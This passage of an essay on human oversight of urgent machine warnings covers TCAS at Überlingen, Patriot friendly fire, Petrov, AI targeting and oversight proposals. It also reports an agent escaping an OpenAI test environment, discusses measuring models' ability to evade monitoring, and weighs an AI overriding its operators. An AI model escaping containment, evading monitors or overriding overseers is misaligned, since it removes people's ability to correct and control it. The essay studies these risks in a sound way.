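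How a result can be checked depends more on whether it has a formal proof than on whether it belongs to software or mathematics. Researchers have formally proved that some programs, including a small operating-system core called seL4, meet an exact specification. Mathematicians without a formal proof are in much the same position as code reviewers. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other AI models to find faults in a promising argument and then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because the models' errors are not independent.

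Urgent claims about the world rarely come with an exact statement that people have already agreed on. "The grid will collapse unless we cut off this district" depends on a demand forecast, the condition of old equipment and how neighbouring operators will react, and most of the operator's doubt is about these premises. Park wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that machines can check, but accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

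Mathematicians can also wait for a check to finish, whereas the grid operator has only four minutes. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reports that Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 but held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished checking it. The delay put nobody in danger. Programmers are under more time pressure because colleagues and customers are waiting for the change, but they can often undo a bad one.

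A proof about the grid could be far smaller than the Riemann proof, and a kernel might check it within seconds. Writing the statement and making sure it describes the real network would be the slow part, as with the Hodge conjecture and its 10,000 lines of definitions. Unless engineers had done that work in advance, the operator would have to judge the system's argument much as a code reviewer judges a large change near a deadline.

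## Case reports of machines that told people to act at once

Pilots, missile crews and early-warning officers have already faced deadlines as short as the grid operator's, with seconds or minutes to respond when a machine warned of a collision or an attack. Official investigators have reconstructed some of these cases in detail, while accounts of others rely on interviews and anonymous sources.

### The collision over Überlingen

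On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo jet carrying two crew were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to calculate how soon they will meet. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how it works. At that height, a voice in the cockpit says "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilots should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, the voice tells them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The designers assumed that crews would respond within five seconds.

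A controller in Zurich was directing both aircraft. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
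| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller misses the call |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend when they heard the TCAS command to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The Boeing's crew obeyed their own TCAS command to descend, so both aircraft kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

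The Tupolev's crew could usefully check very little. They could see the Boeing's lights, but people can hardly judge height or distance from lights at night, and the aircraft were approaching each other at about 365 metres a second. The navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them. The controller then told them it was on their right, but it was on their left. They could not see which command the Boeing's crew had received, and the BFU thinks the captain may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way.

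The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS commands would also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed them.

The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any commands. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and technicians had switched off his visual collision alert and the main telephone system for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and phoned three times without getting through.

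The crews had also learned different rules. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, while the Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS. Under international guidance, pilots were to use their best judgement, which didn't settle what to do when a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions.

There had been warnings before Überlingen. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend just before TCAS commanded it to climb. Its crew kept descending towards an aircraft that was descending on its own TCAS command. The crews could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the 747's final dive seriously injured nine people. EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organisation, described another case in a safety bulletin issued just after Überlingen.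 A busy controller had told a Boeing 737 to descend seconds before TCAS commanded the oncoming aircraft to descend too.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, tightened its procedures to stress that pilots should follow a TCAS command and never manoeuvre against it, even if a controller tells them to. The 2002 version of TCAS could reverse its commands during an encounter, but only under conditions that two aircraft descending side by side never met. A version published in 2008 allows more reversals.

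### Why pilots can defer to TCAS

The new rule requires pilots to defer to TCAS. The BFU accepts that pilots should in principle have the final say, but says that in this situation a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Several features of the system make this position reasonable.

TCAS has a narrow task. It works from the distance, height and closing speed of another aircraft, and its basic commands are to go up, go down or level off, so it doesn't have to forecast how a whole network will behave. The same situation recurs often enough for engineers to learn from it. By the time of the Überlingen collision, American airlines had used TCAS for about a decade, Europe and Japan had run their own trials, and engineers had revised the system to reduce needless alerts and large changes of height.

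Following a mistaken command usually does little harm, because it typically moves an aircraft by 300 to 500 feet, though a sudden manoeuvre can injure passengers and disturb other traffic. A collision can kill everyone aboard both aircraft, so under the threshold rule pilots should comply even when a collision is fairly unlikely.

The need to coordinate gives even pilots with excellent judgement a further reason to comply. If each of two crews independently goes against its command one time in ten, they will go the same way 18% of the time. A captain who overrides the machine for a good reason can still cause a collision, because the other crew is relying on that captain to obey.

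Many pilots don't obey TCAS commands. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined radar records of 1,176 commands issued over a year in the busiest part of European airspace. For some types of command, pilots responded correctly only about a third of the time. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, quotes figures from the study's first edition, in which pilots followed 38% of commands correctly and manoeuvred the opposite way in response to 34%. Airbus, also citing EUROCONTROL, puts incorrect responses at just over 40%.

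These figures depend heavily on what counts as correct. A pilot told to climb who climbs too slowly is counted as incorrect, as is one who dives. The study's second edition added a method that allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change direction. Even so, FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots didn't climb or descend fast enough, and that opposite responses reached 22%. The study didn't investigate why, but it found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft.

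One possible reason is lack of practice. The radar data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial commands, or about one every 7,000 hours. The captain of the Boeing at Überlingen had flown 851 hours in the previous year, and at that rate a pilot would hear a real command about once every eight years. A grid company that wanted its operators to obey one particular alarm without hesitation would have to drill them, because a written rule would probably not be enough.

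### The Patriot shootdowns

Testing a narrow system isn't enough if nobody acts on the results. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews used Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, to protect troops from ballistic missiles. Its software classified objects on radar, and its two worst mistakes killed three airmen.

The first case was on the night of 22 March, when a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the battery's crew thought they were the target. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley's (2007) US Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. In the second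 case, Patriot classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing its pilot.

The Tornado should have identified itself by replying automatically to a coded radio signal, but the battery received no valid reply. The aircraft's equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the two men aboard to be working normally. The missing reply was weak evidence of an attack, though the Patriot crew may have taken it as independent confirmation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this identification system had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. The crew also couldn't easily check with anyone else. Flight International reports that the battery was operating autonomously because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

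The two governments emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the US military found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" after the Tornado's identification equipment failed. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. In Britain, Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery had misidentified the aircraft, but that several other factors had contributed. The British inquiry also criticised the crew's training, the rules for opening fire and Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles, which it thought too loose for the known Iraqi threat.

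Hawley describes a culture among Patriot crews of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information was never included in the operators' training. Drills taught them to carry out routines rather than handle confusing situations. Deferring to TCAS is reasonable partly because its engineers used experience in service to improve it, whereas Patriot's developers had similar evidence and didn't fully address it.

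The record against real missiles was very good. The Defense Science Board counted nine attacks on areas that Patriot was defending, and the crews stopped eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same campaign, and the crews shot down two of them, or about one in 20,000. Even at that low rate, two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, because there were only nine real missiles.

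As with the grid system's log, the overall success rate doesn't show differences between kinds of warning. When crews fired at something the system had classified as a ballistic missile, they were right nine times out of ten. The one time they fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, the target was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate for anti-radiation missile warnings.

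A grid alarm could have the same problem. Suppose a system checks the network every minute and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, or about five times a year. If a collapse threatens once a decade, only about 2% of alarms will be genuine, which is below the 5% threshold for cutting off the district.

The U.S. Army expressed regret for the deaths and said it had changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. A new coordination centre was meant to give crews more information than two people in a van could gather. According to Hawley, tests of the revised system in 2006 still produced friendly-fire incidents all too often.

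Giving operators more control does little good if they still have only ten seconds and no better information. A safe corridor seems more promising, because commanders can agree in advance that crews won't fire at aircraft inside it. It can fail, for instance, if a damaged aircraft has to leave it or an enemy learns where it is.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov had more time to decide than the Patriot crews, but far more was at stake. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov could not order a counterattack, but he had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and a missile typically takes less than thirty minutes to arrive.

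Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm, and no missiles came. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches. The public account depends largely on interviews Petrov gave years later, rather than on a published official investigation like the one after Überlingen.

By his account, Petrov couldn't inspect how the computers had reached their conclusion, so he considered whether it made sense. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because firing only five would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver it. He also didn't fully trust the warning system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He concluded that the alarm was false, though he wasn't certain.

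Bayes' rule can formalize Petrov's reasoning. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would begin with only five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show only five. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by fifty. To use this evidence, Petrov needed to know something about nuclear strategy, but he didn't need to understand the software.

This kind of check catches only faults that produce implausible warnings. If the computers had wrongly reported five hundred missiles, the size of the attack would have given him no reason for doubt. The check could also have led him to dismiss a small but real attack. The radar was a better safeguard because it didn't rely on the satellites, though it would have detected real missiles only later in their flight. Waiting for it was much like a holding action. Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by comparing the warnings with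 readings from a satellite in a different orbit.

Some planners now hope that AI will give decision-makers more time by recognising launches sooner. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that it will. Even a very accurate system could make a rare mistake, and that mistake could lead to nuclear war, so people would have to check each warning. If AI recognised a launch three minutes sooner but its warning took an extra five minutes to verify, decision-makers would have two minutes less than before. They would gain time only if people could check the new warnings about as quickly as the old ones.

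### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

In air defence and early warning, the speed of a missile sets the deadline, but in targeting, commanders can create one by demanding faster decisions. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, and their main example is the Israeli military's reported use of AI in Gaza.

The reports come from interviews with anonymous intelligence sources that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. The sources described several systems, including the Gospel and Lavender, that suggested targets for bombing. One source said automation had increased output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another said officers spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Sources also described pressure from above, and one said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

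According to the same reports, about 10% of Lavender's suggestions were mistakes, and some of the people wrongly marked had little or no connection to a militant group. If the officers checked only whether the target was male, they could have caught a woman marked by mistake but not a man with no militant links. Such approvals would fail the test for meaningful oversight, because most of the bad suggestions would pass as easily as the good ones. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the practice also breaches the duty under the laws of war to take precautions before an attack.

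The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel to help produce targets, but it rejected the account of Lavender. In April 2024 it said it had no AI system for identifying militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. The figure of twenty seconds remains an allegation by anonymous sources.

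Both accounts could be accurate on this point, because the military described its rules, while the sources described what they said people did under pressure. A short final approval could also be reasonable if another analyst had already spent hours on the same target, though the sources didn't describe that. Records of how long each officer spent, what evidence they opened and which suggestions they rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the military hasn't published any.

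If the reports are accurate, the officers' problem was mostly the number of targets they had to review. The reports don't suggest that each target would have lost its value within twenty seconds, so extra reviewers could have helped the officers, but not the Patriot crew.

American forces have also used AI to support targeting. ARI, a US policy group, summarised press reports from early 2026 that the military had used Claude in a raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran. The model reportedly ran within the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon program that processes intelligence and helps identify targets. ARI describes people as making the final decisions, but says it is unclear whether they could properly assess the system's recommendations at the speed of the campaign.

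The paper also refers to targeting errors in Iran. In March 2026, a group of US senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, about civilian casualties and the bombing of a school. The letter shows that members of Congress took the question seriously, but it doesn't establish that AI suggested the school as a target or that anyone approved the strike too quickly. Hegseth's published strategy calls for adopting AI at "wartime speed", which shows the department's priorities but not how analysts check a recommendation. These reports are therefore good evidence that AI is part of targeting, but they reveal little about how well people oversee it.

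### Missing cases and missing arguments

These cases can't show how often people or machines fail, because disasters are much more likely than routine successes to produce a public report. The Überlingen collision led to a long investigation, while most of the 1,256 commands in the European radar data probably led to a few seconds of climbing or descending and some paperwork. Someone who read only about the Tornado might never learn that Patriot crews engaged nine missiles.

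Some failures are under-reported. A collision is obvious, but a military may never discover that it approved the wrong target, or may keep the discovery secret. Petrov's story became famous because the alarm was false and he reported it as false. If other officers accepted false alarms that their superiors then dismissed, the public may never have heard about those cases.

In most of these cases, people could also find out afterwards what the machine had done. Investigators could explain that TCAS sent the Tupolev up and the Boeing down because the Boeing was about fifty feet lower and the system avoids making aircraft cross paths. They could also identify the conditions that had prevented TCAS from reversing its instructions, and engineers could then change those conditions. ARI points out that older military systems such as Patriot follow written rules that engineers can trace, whereas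 modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data. When a modern AI system makes a mistake, it may be much harder to establish why, and so to know whether a correction has worked.

The biggest difference from the grid case is that none of the older machines presented an argument. TCAS gave a one-word command, Patriot labeled a radar track, and the Soviet computers reported a count of launches. Nobody had to decide whether a long justification was sound, so the cases provide little evidence about whether people would judge one well. They are better evidence about what people do when they have only a command, their training and a few independent readings.

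An argument might have helped in some of these cases. If TCAS had been able to tell the Tupolev's captain that the Boeing was descending, he might have climbed. But a modern system could also have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt by arguing that the first five missiles were aimed at command centres and that hundreds more would follow. Petrov would then have had less than half an hour to judge whether this was true or only convincing.

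## Rules and proposals meant to keep oversight meaningful

Petrov could report the five missiles as a false alarm because making that report was his job, he knew something about nuclear strategy, he stayed calm enough to use what he knew, and he presumably wanted to avoid a needless war. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four similar conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that a person who lacks any of these can't reliably reduce risk, which they take to be the aim of oversight.

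### Four conditions for effective oversight

Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the risk. A person has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or nobody acts on their answer. The grid operator has causal power because the district stays connected unless the operator approves the cut. But a deadline can reduce that power. If the cut takes three minutes to carry out, the operator has one minute to decide. The operator's causal power does not depend on being able to follow the system's argument.

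It makes much more difference to epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible response would achieve. But Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge. To decide about the district, the operator needs to know only whether the chance of a collapse is above 5%, and a dip on the frequency meter could be enough to show that. The operator still wouldn't know enough to sacrifice the transformers, because the threshold for that decision is about 91%.

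A person with self-control can choose any available action, carry it out, and stay focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Grid operators may also struggle to stay focused for months and then face four minutes of intense pressure.

Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk. Their employer can change what they want, even though a deadline doesn't. A company that punishes operators for blackouts but never for needless cuts gives them good reason to approve every request. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

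According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An operator who approved the transformer request without enough knowledge would therefore not be fully responsible, even though the log would show the approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than overseers who had a meaningful choice.

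*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also distinguishes the person who intervenes in real time from the people who monitor the system over weeks and can redesign or retrain it. A grid company could move much of the checking to the monitoring group, which has the two days that the operator lacks.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of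 electricity, so Article 14 would probably cover the grid system.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it by amending the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

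When it does apply, a company could probably comply without giving the operator any way to judge an urgent request. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much an overseer must understand. The company could teach operators about the system's typical errors, explain the display and install a stop button. The operator still couldn't tell whether the system was wrong about a particular request. Pressing the button would leave the district connected, just as refusing would, so the network might collapse even though the AI system had stopped safely.

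The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. A second grid operator would help much less if both had the same four minutes and neither had read the argument, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

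In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that the Act relies on oversight without giving evidence that it works, and leaves standards bodies to define it. They argue that real-time supervision is often infeasible. For systems too fast for people to supervise, such as engine fuel-injection pumps, engineers set limits in advance and let a machine enforce them. This works if the engineers understand the system and have foreseen the situations it will face. They could set such limits for familiar kinds of grid failure, but the limits might not cover a new kind.

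### Human judgement in military decisions

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* says the directive has useful safeguards on testing, interfaces and operator control, but criticizes it for not defining "judgment". An operator who only scanned a recommendation could satisfy the requirement, and so could a system that acted without anyone's approval.

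Some flexibility is sensible because shooting down an incoming rocket and bombing a building require different amounts of thought. But a commander who wants faster decisions can use that flexibility to call a very brief approval "appropriate".

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even a written promise to keep humans involved would be easy to meet, because an officer who approved a target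 after twenty seconds would count as involved.

### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to be more specific, and proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated vehicles. Drivers with less than about three seconds couldn't form even a minimal picture of what was happening, and their awareness kept improving noticeably until about seven seconds.

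For an upper limit, ARI cites combat studies in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made targets much harder to identify. That evidence is weaker because the delays gave soldiers outdated information, whereas a pause gives them time to think.

The rule would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as those protecting tanks from rockets, and commanders could waive it when they needed to. ARI accepts that an enemy without such a rule might gain an advantage by acting faster. But it argues that American forces already work with delays from slow communications, and that even fast air defences leave their supervisors a few seconds.

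A more serious problem is that five seconds is too short to check much. It is enough time to read about twenty words at an average speed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had up to ten seconds, and ARI concedes that its rule wouldn't have solved their problem. The rule's exemption for incoming missiles also depends on software identifying them correctly. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the rule might not even have applied.

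The officers in Gaza reportedly took about twenty seconds per target, four times ARI's minimum. A much longer minimum might have helped them, since their superiors set the deadline. At 100 targets a day, a ten-minute minimum would require about seventeen hours of work, which three officers could share. ARI would allow this, because commanders could require longer reviews where civilians are nearby or the harm is permanent. A minimum review time can't help the grid operator, because any minimum long enough for a proper check would run past the deadline.

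### Asking only about irreversible actions

A company could instead give people more time per decision by asking them about fewer actions. The AI system would carry out reversible actions by itself and request approval only for irreversible ones. If 10 of the operator's 400 requests a shift involved irreversible actions, checking only those at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 400.

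Someone other than the system proposing an action should decide whether it is reversible. A series of reversible steps can also add up to permanent harm. The grid system might drain its emergency batteries 2% at a time, and each step would be easy to reverse until a power line failed and the batteries were empty.

The rule also treats refusal as the safe answer, even though refusing is unsafe when the warning is true. People must still make the decisions that require the most certainty, such as sacrificing the transformers, and the rule doesn't make the arguments for those decisions any easier to judge. It would work best if the company used the time saved to prepare for them.

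### Claims that a machine can check

Park proposes that an AI system doing consequential reasoning should have to state in a formal language the claims that the decision depends on, with a proof or certificate. Independent tools could then check those claims without relying on the system's own account of why it is right.

The system might prove a statement about the grid such as "if demand reaches this level, and these lines can carry no more than this much current, then no setting of the switches prevents an overload". A proof checker could confirm, perhaps within seconds, that the conclusion follows from the premises. The operator would then only need to compare a short list of premises with the meters, which would be much better than relying on sixteen hours of unchecked argument.

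But a flawless proof can make its premises look more certain than they are. If a proof has twelve independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 54%. Without other evidence for the conclusion, that would be more than enough to justify cutting off the district but far too little to justify sacrificing the transformers.

People still have to write the statements and notice missing premises, so Park wants the United States to fund the training of mathematicians and set up public institutions with their own access to AI models. That way, the people who judge the systems wouldn't depend on the companies that build them. This work would have to begin before an emergency started.

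### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test people rather than the AI system's claims. Auditors first spend time inside an AI company learning how it works. They then choose pieces of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, some at random and others because there are signs that nobody has looked at the work closely.

The auditors study the work without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice so that they can't cram. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one person has to explain what the team did and why. The auditors try to establish what people understood when they approved the work.

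If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on that work until somebody shows that they understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Staff can appeal to a review board, and the company may not punish individuals for failing. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check their work more carefully if they know they might have to explain it. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

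A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction $f$ of all projects would fail and the auditors choose $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, each audit has a 75% chance of picking one that passes. The chance that seventeen all pass is $0.75^{17}$, or about 0.75%, so seventeen audits have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With sixteen audits, the chance is just under 99%.

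The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors recognise every one. If they notice only half, seventeen audits have about a 90% chance of finding a failure, and a 99% chance takes 35 audits. If only 5% of projects would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits even if the auditors miss none.

A small number of audits can also show that a company has a problem while leaving nearly all its failing projects unexamined. If a company completed 1,000 projects in a quarter and 250 would fail an audit, seventeen audits would uncover about four of the 250.

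Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company, and competition could lead companies to weaken them. More fundamentally, the grading excludes the inner workings of AI models, because nobody in the industry understands them well enough to explain them. The grid system's developers could therefore give an excellent account of how they trained it without knowing why it would cut off this district. For urgent decisions, a similar audit of the engineers who agreed on the emergency conditions in advance might be more useful, since they should be able to explain every condition.

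### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

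The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. It says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because an agent escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments in September, and the company says it responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, at a cost to its competitive position. But a voluntary pause by one company is much easier to arrange than a shared limit.

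Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability of $p_i$ to the token that actually came in position $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers measure the loss, $L$, after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing for perplexity as a measure. Pachocki published the company's own figures even though they help its competitors.

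Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks.

One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

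Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic also worries companies could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train models.

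Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The measure of evasion is closest to what oversight needs, but none of the three directly measures whether a person can check a model's reasons before a deadline. A limit on intelligence would mainly help people understand a model's reasoning, and would do little to relieve the shortage of time.

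### When a model has reasons nobody can verify

Anthropic also asks its models to accept human oversight even when they disagree with it. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) introduced a document that the company uses to train its general-access Claude models. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety ahead of its other aims, including its own ethical judgement. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without knowing it.

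Claude's constitution acknowledges that Claude may sometimes be confident, and correct, that overriding people would do good. But those people don't have Claude's evidence and can't yet verify its reasoning or motives, so under the constitution Claude should act in a way they can trust based on the evidence they do have. It may argue, and may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down to get its way.

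A grid system that followed these rules would warn the operator as clearly as it could, offer whatever evidence the operator could check, and leave the district connected if the operator refused. If the warning was correct, the network would collapse even though the system had identified a way to prevent it. In the earlier example, the loss from that mistake is 190 units.

The threshold rule shows why people might accept that loss. Suppose an override gains 190 units when the system is right, but a system with bad judgement or bad values would do 19,000 units of harm by overriding people. Allowing overrides is then worse on average if the chance of that harm is above 190/19,190, or about 1%. Nobody can currently inspect a model closely enough to be sure the chance is lower. If people could confirm that it was, the same calculation would favour giving the system more freedom, so it matters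 that the constitution's priority on safety is for the current period.

This argument is weaker if justified overrides would often save many lives, or if people are so poor at judging warnings that they refuse most of the true ones. It also concerns what a model should do, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will do it. So the company would still need a switch that the system can't use without the operator.

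### Whether people can be justly governed by reasons they cannot assess

If a regional government gave the AI system standing authority to decide which districts lose electricity in an emergency, people in those districts could reasonably ask what gives it the right, even if it chose well. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theories have always assumed that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds.

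The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons accessible to all. Rost thinks a superintelligent ruler would fail this test because citizens couldn't assess its justifications. But Rawls's test applies mainly to the basic rules. Citizens might understand and accept a law that lets the system disconnect one district for thirty minutes, even if few could follow its reasons for choosing their district.

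Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to deference. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Patients needn't understand a dentist's reasoning if following the advice leaves them with healthier teeth than they would otherwise have had, but they do need some way to assess the dentist's record. Rost sees two difficulties in assessing the record of a far more capable AI system. Its actions change the world, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. If the grid stays up after a cut, for example, people may not know whether it would have failed without the cut. The system might also learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

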